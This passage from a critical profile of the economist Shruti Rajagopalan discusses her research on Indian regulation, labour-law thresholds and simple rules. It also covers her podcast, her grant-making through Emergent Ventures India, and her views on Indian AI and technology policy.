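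The warning about hiring was right, but the "phantom" label was mostly wrong. Nearly all the women surveyed who took leave after the reform got the full six months. The survey leaned towards larger firms, and small ones may well follow the law less often, but the jobs disappeared because employers expected to comply. The label does fit the law's requirement for a crèche at workplaces with more than 50 employees, since over three quarters of the respondents at such firms said there wasn't one.

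Rajagopalan's guess on the podcast that the law would help "maybe a few thousand women at best" also looks far too low. Ghosh and colleagues had records of 15.6 million women in formal work, nearly 5 per cent of a labour force of 330 million. The law was not clearly bad for those it covered, either. The same researchers estimate that the longer leave was worth about 30 per cent of the female wage bill to women and cost employers about 25 per cent, with lost jobs adding another 2 per cent.

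Indian cities require buildings to stand well back from the street and provide parking, and they set minimum sizes for flats. These rules use up expensive land and push poor families into slums. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok are persuasive about the damage, but they trace the rules to British officials who wanted bungalows with gardens. That origin raises a different doubt, because a government that keeps an inherited rule for seventy years may just be failing to repeal it.

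### Would fewer laws help?

Rajagopalan and Tabarrok recommend what they call presumptive laissez-faire, under which a weak state leaves a matter to the market unless it has a strong reason to assign its few competent people to it. Tabarrok asks readers to imagine an American government with a tenth of its present budget. It would keep its most valuable programmes and drop the rest, rather than cut every programme by 90 per cent. They think India should start with clean water, clean air, and law and order, and take on more as it grows richer and people come to trust the state.

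The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes an Indian state that can manage highly complex tasks but fails at much more ordinary ones. This is a problem for the argument, because if every new law drew on one common stock of capacity, the hard tasks should suffer first. Teacher absence doesn't fit either, since absent teachers aren't away enforcing other laws, such as a ban on plastic straws.

In the podcast they cite India's elections and the Delhi Metro as evidence, since the state succeeded there by making the task a priority. Those successes show that priorities matter, but not that repealing other laws would bring the teacher back. The argument is much stronger for the courts, where the same judges hear all the cases. Tabarrok has studied building projects in Mumbai with Vaidehi Tandel, Sahil Gandhi and Shamika Ravi, and says that litigation lengthens construction by about 30 per cent. Each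 additional rule is another ground for a lawsuit, and even a weak suit is worth filing when the delay itself is a threat.

Another objection is that the Indian state is too small. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) called the state part of both the problem and the solution, and said it was absent from places where it was needed. Rajagopalan does not deny this. In a talk for Manthan, an Indian lecture forum, she supported both fewer commands from the top and more state capacity. She is less careful in the podcast, where she says that without a rollback of regulation, it wouldn't be enough even if everyone in India were a policeman or a judge.

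Elite imitation may also be only part of the reason the state took on so much. In 2026 she interviewed an economist and a political scientist about their book on the history of India's development, in the Mercatus Center's *Arvind Subramanian and Devesh Kapur on India’s Precocious Development Odyssey*. (Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser, was one of her and Tabarrok's examples of the foreign-trained elite.) The book's theme is that India, unusually, tried to develop when it was already a democracy. Poor voters also make demands of the state, and a government that needs their votes will promise more than it can deliver, whether or not its advisers studied in America.

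### Simple rules

"Simple Rules for the Developing World" (2021) turns from how many laws a weak state should have to what kind. It starts from *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995), in which the American legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that most law should rest on a few principles, such as private property, freedom of contract and compensation when the state takes land. As Rajagopalan and Rizzo (2021) summarise his reasoning, lawyers and economists look for the best rule for each situation, but a system of many finely adjusted rules is expensive to obey and enforce, and nobody can be sure what it requires. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of adjusting the rules so finely.

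Rajagopalan and Tabarrok argue that the weaker the state, the simpler its laws should be. For example, one city might ban buildings over 20 metres, while another lets an official refuse any building that is "out of keeping with the area". A wise and honest official could get better results with the second rule, since some tall buildings do no harm. But a dishonest one could sell approvals, and a court may need years to decide whether his decision was right. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a building breaks the first rule. Posner made a related suggestion in 1998, that poor countries should choose rules that reduce the need for expensive legal institutions, for example by enforcing only written contracts.

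The weakness of the idea is that a simple rule can still be a bad one. Twenty-six weeks of maternity leave was a simple rule, and large employers followed it, but young women lost jobs. Simple property rules also favour whoever already holds the property. In Bihar in 1950, strict protection of title would have been easy to apply but would have left the zamindars with their estates. Epstein would respond by comparing whole systems rather than single cases, weighing the bribes and delays under a flexible rule against the mistakes under a rigid one. For permits and licences in a country with India's courts, that comparison probably favours the rigid rule. It helps much less with land reform, where people disagreed about who ought to own the land.

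### Other co-authors

Most of her other academic co-authors also come from her years in Virginia and New York. She and Richard Wagner wrote "Constitutional Craftsmanship and the Rule of Law" (2013), about how far good constitutional design can secure the rule of law. She wrote the introduction to the 2021 special issue of the European Journal of Law and Economics on Epstein's simple rules with Mario Rizzo, who had read her dissertation drafts in New York. She also wrote "Liberalism in India" (2015) for Econ Journal Watch with G. P. Manish, Daniel Sutter and Lawrence White. It is a history of classical liberal thought in the country, including the liberals who opposed the planning she studied in her dissertation.

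## What does she do at Mercatus besides academic research?

Much of Rajagopalan's work at the Mercatus Center is for people who don't read economics journals. The center's India Political Economy Program publishes policy papers and her podcast. She also runs Emergent Ventures India and writes a newsletter, in which she has written at length about AI.

### The 1991 Project

Rajagopalan's 1991 Project publishes essays, policy papers and data on the Indian economy, in the hope of reviving debate about reforms that would help it grow. In 1991 India nearly ran out of foreign currency, and a new government used the crisis to undo much of the planned economy by abolishing most industrial licences, cutting tariffs and letting in more foreign investment. The Mercatus Center presents that year as the economic counterpart to 1950, when the Constitution gave Indians political freedoms.

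The project also records oral histories of the politicians, officials and economists who carried out the reforms. Laws and budgets show what changed in 1991, but rarely how the reformers overcame opposition. The people who remember are growing old, and they have reason to exaggerate their own part in a success. The project also plans to collect policy documents and timelines, which should help historians check the interviews and the written record against each other.

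Two research scholars, Kadambari Shah and Shreyas Narla, work with her on the project. The three discussed their work on competition policy, digital markets, the goods and services tax and labour law in *Kadambari Shah and Shreyas Narla on Continuing the Reform Agenda*, a Mercatus Center podcast episode from Narendra Modi's third term as prime minister.

### Why firms stay at nine workers

About 95 per cent of India's industrial units have fewer than ten workers. In *Why Indian Firms Don't Scale*, Rajagopalan and Shah (2024) blame this mainly on labour law, which they say regulates too much and applies too early in a firm's life.

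The Factories Act of 1948 requires spittoons in convenient places and lavatory walls tiled to a height of 90 centimetres. An employer who doesn't have the workroom floor cleaned every week can go to prison for up to three months. Most of these rules apply once a firm has ten workers, as do the laws on medical insurance, maternity benefit and gratuity (a lump sum for departing employees). More laws apply at 20 workers, and at 100 a firm needs the government's permission to lay people off.

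Their main figure comes from the economists Amrit Amirapu and Michael Gechter, who estimated that the rules raise a firm's labour cost per worker by 35 per cent once it passes the threshold. Suppose a worker costs 100 a month and produces goods worth 150. A firm with nine workers makes a profit of 450. If it hires a tenth, every worker costs 135 and the profit falls to 150. The firm would need 30 workers to get back to 450, so an owner who can't grow that fast does better to stop at nine.

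The 35 per cent figure is inferred from a 2005 census, in which the number of firms drops sharply at ten workers. Rajagopalan and Shah acknowledge that some owners may have had more workers than they reported. To that extent, the law led owners to hide jobs rather than cut them, though a firm that hides workers also finds it hard to borrow and expand.

The state barely enforces these rules. In 2012 India had 3,171 labour inspectors for 7.7 million establishments, so each establishment could expect a visit about once in five years. Rajagopalan and Shah argue that the rules can still cost firms a lot, because an inspector who does come can always find a violation and ask for a bribe, and because larger firms get more visits. This is plausible, but it seems hard to reconcile with Rajagopalan's earlier prediction that most employers would ignore the longer maternity leave, which is also required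 only of employers with ten or more workers.

They would prefer to repeal most of these laws and replace them with a short standard contract that employers and workers could adjust, keeping inspections for dangerous work. Failing that, they would raise the threshold to 1,000 workers for most laws and 10,000 for those that involve the government in disputes and closures. Part of their evidence that higher thresholds help comes from Rajasthan, which in 2014 doubled its threshold for factories that use power, from 10 workers to 20. Output then rose, according to the Indian government's economic survey. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the effects of multiplying the threshold by a hundred.

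The larger difficulty is that the laws Rajagopalan and Shah would lift from almost every firm in India include requirements for medical insurance and a committee to hear complaints of sexual harassment, as well as rules about spittoons. They argue that people in a workplace of eleven can bargain face to face, and that the present rules leave most workers in informal jobs with little protection anyway. This is convincing for a small workshop but much less so for a factory with 900 workers. The Bombay textile mills where demands for labour law began averaged about 1,400 workers.

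Parliament had merged 29 central labour laws into four codes in 2019 and 2020, but these were not in force when the paper appeared. The codes raised the size at which a firm needs government permission for layoffs from 100 workers to 300, but left most other thresholds at 10 or 20. Rajagopalan and Shah (2025) made the same complaint in a newspaper article, *New labour code*, the following February.

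### The podcast and the newsletter

Rajagopalan has hosted the podcast Ideas of India since 2020. Every two weeks, she releases a new episode, usually a long conversation with one guest about a book or a piece of research. The Mercatus Center had numbered 148 episodes by 19 November 2026. A regular series features young scholars on the academic job market, who are finishing a doctorate or a first research post and have a new paper to present. Few people outside their field would otherwise hear about their work so early. Guests in the autumn of 2026 included Merve Demirel, on why moving away for university is harder on Indian women than fees and rent alone would make it, and Vaibhav Rathi, on how slow officials delay investment.

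She prepares thoroughly for interviews. In the Mercatus Center's *2022 in Review*, an interview with her producer, she says that preparing for Lant Pritchett, who had written over 100 papers, was like sitting an exam. Their conversation filled two episodes. Pritchett argued that development economists neglect economic growth because they prefer narrow questions that a randomised trial can answer. In such a trial, researchers choose by lot which schools or villages get a programme and compare them with the rest. Rajagopalan agrees about growth but sees more value in the trials than he does. She thinks that if photographing teachers reduces their absence in one place, economists have learned something, though not that cameras are the way to educate children. Some listeners were furious at how one-sided the episode seemed, while others were delighted that someone had finally made the argument.

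She is often better at drawing out how two guests differ than at pressing one of them. In 2022 she asked both Ramachandra Guha and Arvind Elangovan whether nationalism means the same thing once there is no colonial ruler to oppose. Guha defended a nationalism that leaves room for criticising the government, while Elangovan wanted to rethink the idea altogether. Rajagopalan sided with Elangovan. She argued that when the leaders of the independence movement became the government, opposing their five-year plans came to look unpatriotic, and that under Modi nationalism has also become tied to one religion.

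In March 2026 Rajagopalan interviewed V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, about financial markets, cryptocurrency and growth. Dozens of listeners told her they were surprised by his openness. She replied in her newsletter, *Get Down and Shruti*, that most of the economic officials she meets are open to new ideas, and that politics determines which ones they can use. She is probably right about the people she meets, but officials who like talking to economists aren't a random sample.

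She started the newsletter in 2022 with a post on population. About one in five of the world's young people live in India, and she expects the country's population to keep growing until 2065 while China's shrinks. Later posts have covered elections, parliamentary seats and weak investment under Modi. She also writes for Indian newspapers. She has written in The Indian Express about why women in the civil service miss out on senior posts, and in The Hindu about the burdens women carry.

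### Emergent Ventures India

Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's fellow blogger, started Emergent Ventures at Mercatus to make grants to individuals with promising ideas. Rajagopalan, who had received a grant herself in 2019, leads the Indian branch. Its applicants use the same form as everyone else and select India from a menu of places where their project will have an effect. She chose the sixth Indian cohort, according to the title of Rajagopalan (2024), *Emergent Ventures India, sixth cohort, post and selection done by Shruti Rajagopalan*.

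The programme had 75 winners by August 2022, and applicants increasingly came from smaller towns, according to Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures India, fourth cohort* (2022). By 2026 it had announced 18 cohorts. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures India, 18th cohort* (2026) lists 22 grants to 25 people, at least eight of them teenagers. A 14-year-old is studying the undeciphered script of the Indus Valley, a 13-year-old is planting firebreaks of fire-resistant native plants, and a medical student is developing a cheaper coronary stent. At least six of the grants are for projects that use or build AI, though this isn't evidence of Rajagopalan's own views on AI.

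Some of the grants go to people who share her interest in policy. The 18th cohort includes an energy expert who argues for market-based reform of the power sector. In *Emergent Ventures India, 16th cohort*, Rajagopalan (2026) announced a grant to Anand Unni for a public policy curriculum in Kerala.

She thinks India has a great deal of talent and that funders get in its way. She wrote in her newsletter that start-ups want early money that is "quick, flexible, and unbureaucratic", and that burying them in paperwork does more harm than good. She contrasts this with the government's schemes. A start-up that wants subsidised computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, has to register through official identity systems and submit a proposal to a committee, which considers whether the project is of national importance. Long applications also favour people who are good at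 writing them, and 14-year-olds from small towns probably aren't.

It is harder to tell whether she picks the right people. Faraz Ahmed Siddiqui, a Mumbai schoolboy, used a travel grant to compete in the International Linguistics Olympiad in Bulgaria and won a silver medal. But he was already on the Indian team, so others had recognised his talent before the grant. The data journalist Rukmini S is a better example. She won her first grant for a podcast about the pandemic and later founded Data For India. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 9th India cohort* (2025) includes her again, but that award came from the same programme, so it isn't independent evidence that the first was a good choice.

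Rajagopalan also mentions the space companies she supported around 2021, before doing so became fashionable. She says they emerged because the government opened the sector to private firms in 2020, so it is hard to credit the grants. A proper test would compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but the cohort announcements name only the winners.

### AI and technology policy

Rajagopalan (2024) took an early and hopeful view of AI in "A New Engine for Human Learning and Growth", an essay for the commentary service Project Syndicate. More than half of India's fifth graders could not read at second-grade level. She imagined an AI tutor teaching a girl in Bihar in her own language, Maithili, correcting her pronunciation and repeating lessons as often as needed. One in three Indian students already paid for private tutoring, so companies would have a huge market and could keep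 the price low. She expected similar gains in hospitals, where most prescriptions are in English though only 15 per cent of Indians speak any, and in courts, which have more than 50 million pending cases.

She acknowledged that AI would spread disinformation and threaten back-office jobs, but thought India had far more to gain than to lose. The essay is a forecast, and she cites no trial of an AI tutor. Over a third of Indians had no smartphone at home, likely including many of the children who are furthest behind.

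By February 2026, when New Delhi hosted an international AI summit, she was writing more about what might stop India from building AI at all. In "India's AI Wedding Buffet", a long newsletter post, she joked that running an India programme had somehow made her "an AI policy person".

Rajagopalan approved of the government's AI guidelines of November 2025, which avoid a general AI law and leave each sector to its existing regulator. The government's press office, PIB, says in its summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), that they favour "innovation over restraint". She saw in them the argument of her paper with Tabarrok against copying rich countries' rules too early, and she had been told that some committee members were given the paper to read. That doesn't show that the paper changed anything, and she says only that the idea may have landed. The policy may not last. Nadkarni (2026)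 reports in *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* that in June the IT minister signalled a possible move away from the government's earlier position.

Her main criticism was of new rules on deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. From 20 February 2026, platforms had three hours to remove a deepfake after a government order, down from 36. A platform that missed the deadline could lose its legal immunity for what users post, so she expected companies to delete posts without questioning the orders. She suggested that an algorithm with published criteria might issue or sort the orders, making them harder for politicians to abuse. But she also argued that no technology could yet identify fakes as accurately as the rules required, and her algorithm would have the same problem.

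She supports strict liability for whoever deploys AI agents, which can take actions such as approving a loan without a person signing off on each one. A bank would have to pay for the harm its agent caused even if the bank had not been careless. She took this from a report by India's central bank, which also proposed lighter regulatory penalties for a bank's first failure if it had followed the prescribed safeguards. As with Epstein's simple rules, the appeal for her is that nobody has to spend years in court dividing the blame. The drawback is that a small lender could have to pay for a fault in a model it rented and could not inspect. It could ask the model's maker for a guarantee but might lack the bargaining power to get one. She has left open what should happen when nobody can trace the deployer.

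Rajagopalan thinks that debates about model safety, bias and data rules overlook what limits India's AI ambitions, starting with electricity. State politicians win votes by promising farmers cheap or free power, and in 2023–24 ten of the 26 states with such subsidies failed to pay their distribution companies in full. The companies recover some of the loss by charging industry more than the power costs to supply. Large customers then build their own plants, which is about 30 per cent cheaper, so the companies lose their highest-paying customers. The companies' accumulated losses had reached about $77 billion by March 2024. She also expects data-centre capacity to grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 8 or 9 by 2030.

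Subsidies haven't solved the problem of making chips. By September 2025 the government had paid out only 12 per cent of its budget for manufacturing incentives across fourteen sectors, and even Samsung waited years for a payment because of discrepancies in its documents. Rajagopalan would put more effort into chip design, since India already has a fifth of the world's design engineers. She was also cautious about Indian AI models. She found that those from Sarvam, a government-backed start-up, were very good at reading documents and recognising Indian speech but well behind ChatGPT and Gemini at general reasoning.

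She also worries about how India taxes foreign investors. In January 2026 India's Supreme Court ruled that the American investment firm Tiger Global owed tax on its $1.6 billion sale of shares in the online retailer Flipkart, even though it had invested through Mauritius when a treaty exempted such gains. Rajagopalan conceded that the Mauritius companies were flimsy, but argued that the government should have closed the loophole for the future instead of taxing past profits. She says foreign investors ask her about this more than anything else.

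Her remedies are reliable power and water, predictable taxes and easier land sales, which she says every manufacturer in India has needed for decades. The list is sensible, but it weakens the labour paper's claim that labour law is the worst burden on Indian firms. A factory owner with nine workers may decide not to hire a tenth because of unreliable electricity as well as labour law.
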